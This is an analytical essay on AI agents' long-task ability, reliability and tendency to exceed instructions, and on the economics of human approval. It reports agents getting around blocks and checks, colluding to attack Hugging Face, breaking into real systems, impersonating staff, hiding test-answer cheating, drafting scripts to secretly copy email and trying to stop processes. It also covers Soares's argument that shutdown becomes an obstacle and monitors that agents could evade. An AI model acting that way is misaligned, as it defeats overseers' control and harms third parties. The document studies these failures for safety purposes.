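The design failures might come partly from missing information. METR's staff know which ideas they have already tried and what they hope to learn next, and a model working from a written brief may not. Giving the same brief to capable researchers from outside METR would show how much this matters. Missing information is less likely to explain the results on the philosophy task, because the model has the whole argument in front of it and doesn't have to build anything. The task is therefore a fairly direct test of judgement, although philosophers often disagree about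 which arguments are good.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), from Narayanan's group, tested AI agents on whole research projects. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. An additional run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

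This is some of the best evidence that agents can show poor judgement even when they execute well, since they could write and run everything the research needed. But two papers is a small sample. The original authors were well qualified to judge because they knew the problems better than anyone, but they may have preferred their own approach. NeurIPS rejects most papers that people submit, so a fairer comparison would include human researchers given the same question, budget and deadline, without the original team's months of discussion.

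Users of the newest models describe a similar split between solving problems and choosing them. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one writer's interpretation of early reactions, not a measurement, but the pattern he describes is what critics of training on model-graded work would expect.

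### Freelance commissions and office work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including 3D models, architectural drawings, videos and small games. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compared its work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it.

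The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in about 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and damaged or unusable files in 18%. Some deliverables had several faults. These agents date from autumn 2025, and today's models are much stronger, so the index is now more useful for its account of agents' failures than for its scores.

The agents had the same brief and files as the freelancers, so missing information probably explains few of the failures. Most look like poor execution, but an agent that submits a damaged file has also misjudged whether the work is finished, unless its harness gave it no way to view a video or 3D model. A freelancer would normally open the file, notice the damage and start again. The projects were less open-ended than the manager's request, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that required talking to the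 client or waiting to see whether it succeeded.

Newer tests of professional work also produce low scores. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Agents get up to eight hours per task and, where possible, use their own developer's harness. In finance, they must search thousands of files for what they need. The Turkish technology site Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) lists the top scores as 12% for Opus 5.5, 10.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Every model scored zero in law.

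These scores partly reflect what the models are allowed to do. The test's makers say safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra ranks first if the three fields with active filters are left out. That part of the shortfall is a design limit. The makers also meant the test to be very hard, so a score of 12% doesn't mean that agents fail 88% of ordinary professional work.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work in November 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including two that had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability. An employee knows a lot about Epoch that a model has to learn from its instructions, so this result could come from missing information as well as poor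 judgement.

### Running a shop

Project Vend is the closest existing experiment to the manager's problem. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, messaged customers and ordered from suppliers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, and Anthropic's account describes the mistakes in enough detail to guess at their causes.

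| What Claude did | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Told customers to pay into an account that it had made up | Execution |
| Priced metal cubes without finding out what they cost, and sold them at a loss | Missing information, which it could have looked up |
| Ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online | Judgement |
| Charged $3 for a drink that staff could get free from a nearby fridge, even after a customer pointed this out | Judgement |
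| Agreed to stop staff discounts, then offered them again within days | Judgement, or poor memory |

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. It had switched to newer models and given Claude better tools, including a customer database and a clearer view of what each item had cost. It also made Claude check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Loss-making weeks became rare. Because Anthropic changed the model and the harness together, the result doesn't show which mattered more, but Anthropic thought the compulsory checks had helped a lot. The checks were much like the analyst's checklist imagined earlier for the manager's agent, because people had worked out what Claude kept forgetting.

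Claude still made odd decisions. When an employee suggested a contract to buy onions months later at a price agreed in advance, Claude was keen on the idea until somebody pointed out that American law bans trading in onion futures. That law is almost certainly covered in a language model's training data, so Claude probably just didn't think to check.

Andon Labs also built a simulated version, which makes the experiment repeatable. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents $500 and a vending machine to stock, with a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, while the one person who tried it ended with $844. But the model's worst run ended with less than $500. Agents typically failed after a small error, such as assuming that an order had arrived when it hadn't. Some never recovered, and one began writing to the FBI about the daily fee. The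 failures didn't cluster around the point where the agent's memory filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't explain them well.

A later edition simulates a full year. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The agents had become much steadier, but they still missed most of the available profit. A simulation also makes business easier in one important way, because an agent can cut a price and see a simulated month of sales within minutes.

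### What the laboratories report about their own research

AI companies increasingly measure how well agents do the companies' own research. These companies have the best data, but they also choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in.

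Success rates varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Agents were therefore not consistently better at coding than at other work. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, so the agent may lack knowledge that OpenAI's engineers have but haven't written down. Monitoring a training run may need judgement about what counts as a problem, but engineers can often write down the warning signs in advance.

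Naam used company data to estimate how long a task agents can do with 80% success. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faulty tools. Other people's extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of this gap comes from timing different people. An expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than the people METR hires, which would leave a gap of roughly three or four times. Researchers may also give agents a different mix of tasks than METR does. The comparison is a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to daily work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

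Anthropic uses a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led". It reported that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The share does not measure the quality of the work, and a company could raise it by handing over more tasks that are easy to delegate.

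METR examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed its staff that autumn. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and thinks AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR's findings suggest that agents can be very valuable while people still choose the research questions, which is roughly the arrangement Karnofsky had in mind for tools.

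### Two agents that both score 70%

An average score can also hide how dependable an agent is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the source of Narayanan's finding that reliability has lagged behind accuracy. The researchers tested models on two benchmarks. Their tests included rewording requests and making tools fail briefly to see how well agents cope with small changes.

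Consistency needs repeated runs. Of the two agents described earlier that both score 70%, the steady one always fails on the same tasks, while the erratic one has a 30% chance of failing on any task. Running each task $k$ times tells them apart. If the agent's chance of success on task $i$ is $p_i$, the expected share of $N$ tasks that it gets right every time is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

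With five runs, this is 70% for the steady agent and about 17% for the erratic one.

Companies have begun to publish figures of this kind. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of financial and data analysis correctly in all five attempts. An agent that got the same questions right on every attempt would need an average accuracy of 62.5% to reach that score, while one with the same independent chance of success on every question and attempt would need about 91%.

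Narayanan calls the erratic agent "pretty useless" to a company that wants to automate work, which is true if nobody can check the results. If somebody can, the erratic agent may be the better one, because it will solve almost any task within five attempts, while the steady agent will never solve the remaining 30%. Even without a checker, taking the majority answer from five attempts would raise the erratic agent's accuracy to about 84%, provided that each task has a single right answer and the agent's mistakes are independent. Voting wouldn't help the manager who wants a plan for reviving sales, because the five attempts would produce five different plans.

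An erratic agent can also be usable if it is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it does 1,000 tasks and fails 300. If it flags 90% of its failures and 10% of its successes as doubtful, a person has to check 340 results. The other 660 contain 30 failures, an error rate of about 4.5%. If the agent were equally confident about everything, the person would have to check all 1,000.

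Real agents fall between the two extremes. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, only about 3% of tasks would have gone the same way in all six runs.

Repeated runs also help explain why an agent failed. If an agent solves a task in four runs out of six, it had enough information and ability, so its two failures came from poor execution or a bad choice it doesn't always make. If it never solves the task, the task may be beyond its ability or may require information nobody gave it. Researchers can't make this distinction in most open-ended experiments, because a month in a shop or a full research project costs too much to repeat many times.

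## Whether an agent on a long task stays within its instructions

Most failures in those tests came from agents doing too little or doing it badly, but an agent can also do too much. Suppose the retail manager asks an agent to investigate the fall in sales and forbids any price change without approval. The approval system then breaks, and the agent finds another way into the pricing system and cuts prices. The cuts may be the right decision, but by making them without approval, the agent has stopped behaving like a tool.

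The set-up could be at fault, for example if a file in the company's system contained an instruction to apply promising discounts at once. The agent could also have shown poor judgement by treating the broken approval system as a technical fault to work around. Or it could have recognised that the manager wouldn't allow the change and made it anyway. The cause would then be the agent's disposition, meaning what a model tends to do when it can do something but has good reason to think it shouldn't.

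Even a well-meaning agent needs judgement to know the limits of its job, because no manager can list everything it shouldn't do. A new employee told to "fix it" knows that this doesn't permit reading a competitor's private files.

### Why a good planner might not remain a tool

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that being good at long tasks and behaving as though one wants things are nearly the same fact. The argument in Soares (2023), *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, goes roughly like this:

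1. A long task in the real world brings obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To succeed anyway, a system has to notice each obstacle, get past it and return to the same target.
3. A system that reliably does this behaves as though it wants the target, whatever is happening inside it.
4. The target may not be the one that its developers trained it on or that its user asked for.
5. Anyone who tries to shut the system down is then another obstacle.

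The first three steps are fairly secure, partly because the third is a definition. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) offers some preliminary evidence for the link between persistence and ability. It used small artificial tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability, and scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on a benchmark of real software problems. But better models do better on most tests, so a high correlation doesn't show that adaptability was the cause.

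Step 4 is the weakest, and Soares says he argues for it even less than for the rest. He compares AI training to human evolution. Wanting good meals and friends who admired them helped our ancestors reproduce, but people later invented birth control, which showed that reproduction had never been their goal.

Step 5 also needs more than persistence, because a system can be persistent and still follow rules. Soares mentions chess programs, which steer towards checkmate however the opponent plays. These programs never move a rook diagonally, because they consider only legal moves. But an agent in a company has no list of legal moves, and some limits look just like obstacles. For example, if a page rejects the agent's password, the page might be faulty, or the company might want to keep the agent out.

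Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* considers an AI tool that only proposes plans. Somebody asks it for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else they have. For almost any goal, the best plan will then be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan needn't say so openly, since it could have people consult the AI constantly and always take its advice. The manager's tool might recommend that it reset the prices itself every hour, and that could well be good advice.

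Armstrong's weakest step is his claim that the tool is "motivated" to bring this about. A program can rank a plan first without trying to get anyone to adopt it, and the manager can say no. One commenter objected that a tool with a finite job would do the job and stop. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but the plan itself can still make the tool an agent. The discussion did not settle how far the argument extends beyond a toy example.

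*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, argues that developers can't make a model docile just by wanting it to be, because they grow models through training instead of writing them line by line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on coding problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, and users reported that it sometimes hid this. Anthropic hadn't asked for cheating, but the training had rewarded cheating that went undetected.

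Yudkowsky and Soares also say that models tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, but they give less support for this claim. The Sonnet example shows that a faulty reward can teach a bad habit, which developers may be able to correct once they notice it. It doesn't show that effectiveness itself produces a general drive.

### Persistence that comes from the prompt or the reward

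A system can keep working on a task even if the model inside it would stop. Rodionov's simplest harness prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early, so some of the persistence came from the harness. Training can make the model itself persistent if developers reward only finished tasks, but they could also reward it for stopping at a limit and reporting the problem.

An experiment from October 2026 shows why the prompt matters. Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, nobody told the agents to hack anything. About 40 of them still probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark involved, and some posed as its staff. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on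 Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

The prompt explains why the agents kept going, but not why some chose impersonation. Most employees told never to give up would still know not to pose as another company's staff. To find out how much the wording contributed, the researchers would need to give the same impossible task to agents that were free to report failure.

Developers could also split long tasks into short ones with a check after each, much as Drexler proposed. A small chance of overstepping at each obstacle adds up over a long task, just as token errors do in LeCun's argument. With checks, somebody can catch the first mistake before the agent builds on it, though the agent still faces the same obstacles. Somebody also has to divide up the task, which is hard when it is open-ended.

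A later reviewer of Soares's post pointed out that a system could pursue a distant goal and also care about acting with integrity, as people can. If it cared about integrity enough, it would put integrity first whenever the two conflicted. Several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence about whether training can produce such a system.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model often looked for a way around a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user.

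In one case, OpenAI's staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on said to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting past the barrier that should have stopped it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

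The set-up was partly at fault, because its instructions contradicted each other and its barrier had a hole in it. The model also showed poor judgement, because the word "only" should have settled the contradiction or at least prompted a question. Forgetting may also have contributed to some incidents. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that a model trained to retain them stayed within bounds for longer.

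In another incident, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and an automated check blocked it. It then worked around the check and wrote openly, both to the user and in its own reasoning, that it was doing so. Forgetting can't explain this behavior, which looks much more like a result of the model's disposition.

A more capable model can seem less obedient even if its disposition hasn't changed. Let $c$ be the chance that a model can find a way past a barrier, and $d$ the chance that it would use one. The share of barriers it gets past is then

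$$c \times d$$

If $d$ stays at 20% while $c$ rises from 1% to 50%, the share rises from 0.2% to 10%. Evaluators can separate the two by counting attempts as well as successes. OpenAI's account suggests that attempts increased, so the new model probably differed in disposition as well as ability.

OpenAI paused access, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it had the power to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks after it restored limited access. Because OpenAI changed the training and the monitoring together, these results don't show how much the model's disposition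 improved.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Also in July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions clearly required each agent to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and counted any other method as a failure.

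An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete that way. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the test would be scored. The set-up therefore gave the agents both a reason to cheat and a way to do it. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its released products and said they would have prevented the incident.

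The agents also showed poor judgement. They believed a grader would read their records to check which method they had used. As far as the investigators could tell, no such check existed, and the agents could have passed with a shortcut they had found within hours. Many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help.

The agents also ignored limits they had recognised, which neither of these problems explains. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack joined in, and hardly any considered telling a person.

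A few agents did respect limits. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email an outsider for access to data, and the agent that had suggested the plan dropped it.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. This comes closest of anything in the 2026 cases to Soares's fourth step, since nobody had asked the agents to help each other in this test. But OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, and one researcher suggested that the agents may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues weren't asked to investigate how training had produced the behaviour. They also relied on AI to read most of the very long records, and they took some time to notice its mistakes.

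About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so the attack is weaker evidence about the products people can buy. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

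The attack prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own hacking test runs. It found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of the runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could search. Claude therefore mistook real computers for part of the exercise.

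Anthropic considers this closer to a harness and operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. In November, the head of Irregular, the company that ran the tests, also blamed a configuration error and not models subverting safeguards, as Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports. That explains how Claude reached real systems, but not what it did once it had evidence that they were real. The three models involved behaved quite differently:

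| Model | What it did when the target seemed real | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and continued | Disposition, though in two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the test |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Wrote that its attack would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026 | Poor judgement |
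| An internal research model | Concluded that the target was real and stopped, after it had already broken in | Better disposition, or clearer evidence |

Mythos 5 shows how hard it can be to separate a model's judgement from its disposition. If training mostly rewards finishing the task, a model may learn to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue. Anthropic says that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of ideal regardless of what the model believed, and that the company will train more on this.

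The newest of the three models behaved best, but each faced a different scenario, and Anthropic warns against treating this as a controlled comparison. A fair test would put all three in the same faulty environment many times. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison also means little without the number of runs each model had.

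### Whether training can keep an agent within its scope

OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits changes ranging from the pre-training data to how it grades the model's behaviour in reinforcement learning. But Transformer notes that Astra is remarkably aware of when it is being evaluated, so it may behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

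Progress hasn't been steady either, as OpenAI's long-running model showed. Scores for staying within scope don't show whether a model that failed had misread its scope, forgotten it or disregarded it.

Training meant to make an agent safer may also have side effects. In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after its context was reset, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's guess, which the company calls uncertain, that the behaviour might come from training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. If the guess is right, the agent learned this disposition in training without anyone intending it.

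Anthropic made another disclosure on 9 October, about work outside hacking tests. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that its agents sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form they had been told not to submit, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. The form is the clearest case because the instruction was explicit. The agents either lost track of it, which would be a failure of ability, or disregarded it.

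Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 public incidents compiled by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. METR wants independent investigators to check whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, but narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

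### What disposition adds to ability and permission

Neither ability nor permission fully explains this behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had clear instructions, and many wrote that they were going beyond them. Greater ability also doesn't change behaviour in a consistent direction. OpenAI's long-running model tried harder than its predecessors to get around restrictions, while the newest of three Anthropic models was the only one to stop.

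Soares was right that the persistence needed for long tasks can also lead a system to exceed the limits set for it. The cases support his claim about hidden targets much less. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them, though by forbidden means.

An agent's tendency to go outside its instructions looks like a trained-in limit, since further training seems able to change it. Unlike the other trained-in limits described so far, this one may affect an agent that does the work well. A company might therefore refuse to let a very capable agent work alone, and anyone who measured only performance would see the unused ability as an overhang.

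An evaluator could measure disposition more directly by repeatedly giving an agent a task in which the permitted route fails and a clearly forbidden one is open, and asking it after each run to state the limit. An agent that crosses the limit and can't state it may have forgotten it, but a better memory wouldn't fix an agent that can state the limit and crosses it anyway. The retail manager probably can't run such a test, and can only restrict what the agent can reach. That would protect the prices, but it wouldn't change what the agent tends to do when it finds a gap in those restrictions.

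## How costs, competition and law decide how much autonomy a system gets

A company that knows what an agent can do and how it tends to behave still has to decide how often a person should check the agent's work. Gwern expects competition to push companies to check less. Liability, disappointing results and regulation push them to check more.

### Why a faster agent makes approval more expensive

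Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, the formula used earlier to show that faster coding speeds up a whole software project only slightly. If human approval takes a share $h$ of a job's time, speeding up everything else can make the whole job at most $1/h$ times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, so $h = 1/2$ and improving the program can at most double their speed. If approval takes a twelfth of the time, the limit is a factor of 12.

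Those two shares can describe the same job at different dates. Suppose a job takes an hour, including five minutes for a person to approve the result. If the agent gets faster and the person doesn't, approval takes up a larger share of the total time.

| Agent's working time | Approval | Approval's share of the total | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 minutes | 5 minutes | 1/12 | 1.09 times |
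| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1/2 | 2 times |
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 10/11 | 11 times |

The approver is as quick and careful in the last row as in the first, but by then causes nearly all of the delay. Gwern expects companies to reach a point where they would replace the approver even with a system that is worse in other respects.

However, Amdahl's law limits only how fast a single job finishes, and a company can run many jobs in parallel. Ten managers can approve ten jobs at once, and one manager can approve a day's work in a batch. A retailer also gains little from deciding on a discount an hour sooner if it has to wait weeks to see the effect. The argument is strongest where delay itself costs money, as in trading.

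Gwern also argues that people can eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves suggested by several programs. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Gwern suggests something similar may be true of airline pilots, since human error causes most accidents. That evidence is weaker, because accident records leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

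### When it pays to remove the approver

A simple rule illustrates the choice. A company should remove the approver when

$$v\,t > \Delta p \times C$$

where $t$ is the time saved, $v$ is what that time is worth, $\Delta p$ is the added chance of an error and $C$ is the cost of the error.

Suppose an approver whose time is worth £30 an hour takes two minutes to approve each action, so removing the approver saves £1 per action. For a small change to a program, doing so might add a 1% chance of a mistake that costs £20 to undo. The expected cost is 20p, so the company should remove the approver. For a payment to a supplier, removing the approver might add only a 0.1% chance of an error, but the error could lose £20,000. The expected cost is £20, so the company should keep the approver.

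This helps explain why coding agents gained autonomy before agents in medicine or payments. Tests can expose many coding errors within minutes, and developers can go back to an earlier version. A company may notice a wrong payment just as quickly but be unable to recover the money. A wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed for months and do permanent harm. The rule also explains some apparent exceptions. Banks let software block suspicious card payments because they can easily unblock them, and trading firms accept the risk of large losses because trading a few microseconds sooner is worth so much to them.

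The risk added by removing an approver depends on the approver as well as the agent. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases and the approver catches half of them, removing the approver raises the rate of uncaught mistakes by 1 percentage point. If the approver catches only 14%, roughly the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the rate rises by less than 0.3 points. Removing a careless approver therefore adds little risk, but the company might do better to find a more reliable check.

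Averages can also mislead, because a thousand copies of an agent can make the same mistake on the same day. Gwern lists fear of such failures, regulation and unusual situations among the things that could slow the adoption of agents. The rule also counts only the costs the company has to pay. If customers or strangers bear most of the harm, a company that follows the rule will remove the approver too early.

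### Adoption without much effect on profit

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about AI at their organisations in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. These figures don't show how often a person has to approve the steps.

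Adoption figures don't show coding far ahead of other uses. Respondents reported agents at scale in IT (12%), knowledge management (11%), software engineering (10%) and manufacturing (3%), according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Asked separately about types of tool, about a fifth said their organisations were scaling coding agents. Coding may therefore lead more in how long agents work unsupervised than in how many companies use them.

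Of the respondents, 60% also expected their organisations to increase investment in AI over the next year, and 32% said their organisations had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it. This demand gives AI developers a strong reason to compete for business customers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a "heated battle" between OpenAI and Anthropic. It reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from listing its shares.

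The benefits to customers are less clear. Of the respondents, 37% attributed some operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. This doesn't show that agents don't increase profits, because the question covered all AI and a company whose gain had doubled would count the same in both years. But the share reporting a large effect, defined as at least 5% of operating profit and "significant" value, also stayed at about 6%. Individual workers were much more positive, with 80% saying AI had made them more productive.

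Companies also seem to overestimate how quickly they can replace people. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Some companies have reversed course. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service staff, but it began recruiting people again in 2025 after its chief executive said cutting costs had lowered quality.

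Running costs are another limit. About a fifth of respondents said these costs had restricted their organisation's use of AI. McKinsey's Michael Chui says the price per token has fallen, but organisations' token use has grown faster. An agent that works alone for hours can therefore be too expensive even if it saves a manager's time.

Tinkoff and colleagues found that the companies reporting the largest gains ("high performers") were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must check the output, and to be working to prevent unauthorised actions. Deciding where checks matter may have helped them use agents more widely. But there were only 92 such respondents, and well-run companies may be better at both setting checks and scaling agents.

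Liability can also discourage autonomy, though it doesn't apply only to agents. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it only gave information and the passenger acted on it. A company can therefore be liable even when a person takes the action, if that person is a customer who relied on bad advice.

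### What OpenAI gave up for safety

OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face shows that a company under competitive pressure will sometimes restrict its own systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access until it had secured them. The company says these changes brought "great cost and delays". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that the computing power used to investigate the attack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

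OpenAI responded by expanding an automated monitor rather than having people approve every action. The monitor checks each token the model produces and passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging something. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

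This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. That is a much smaller burden than a human approver who doubles the time each job takes, but an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 more actions in the hour before staff had to stop it. Automated monitoring is therefore better suited to mistakes that people can undo than to a payment or an attack on another company.

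After another incident in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

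OpenAI also restricted what customers can do. It concluded that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most powerful hacking tools (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). The limits on GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, are stricter. OpenAI acknowledges that they block some legitimate security research and make the model less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*). Before expanding its own use of the model, OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them.

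Only some of these measures reduce autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense. Blocking internet access reduces an agent's agency by removing tools, and refusing certain requests restricts the subjects it will work on. Control Room is closer to a limit on autonomy, because it lets OpenAI interrupt work that would otherwise continue.

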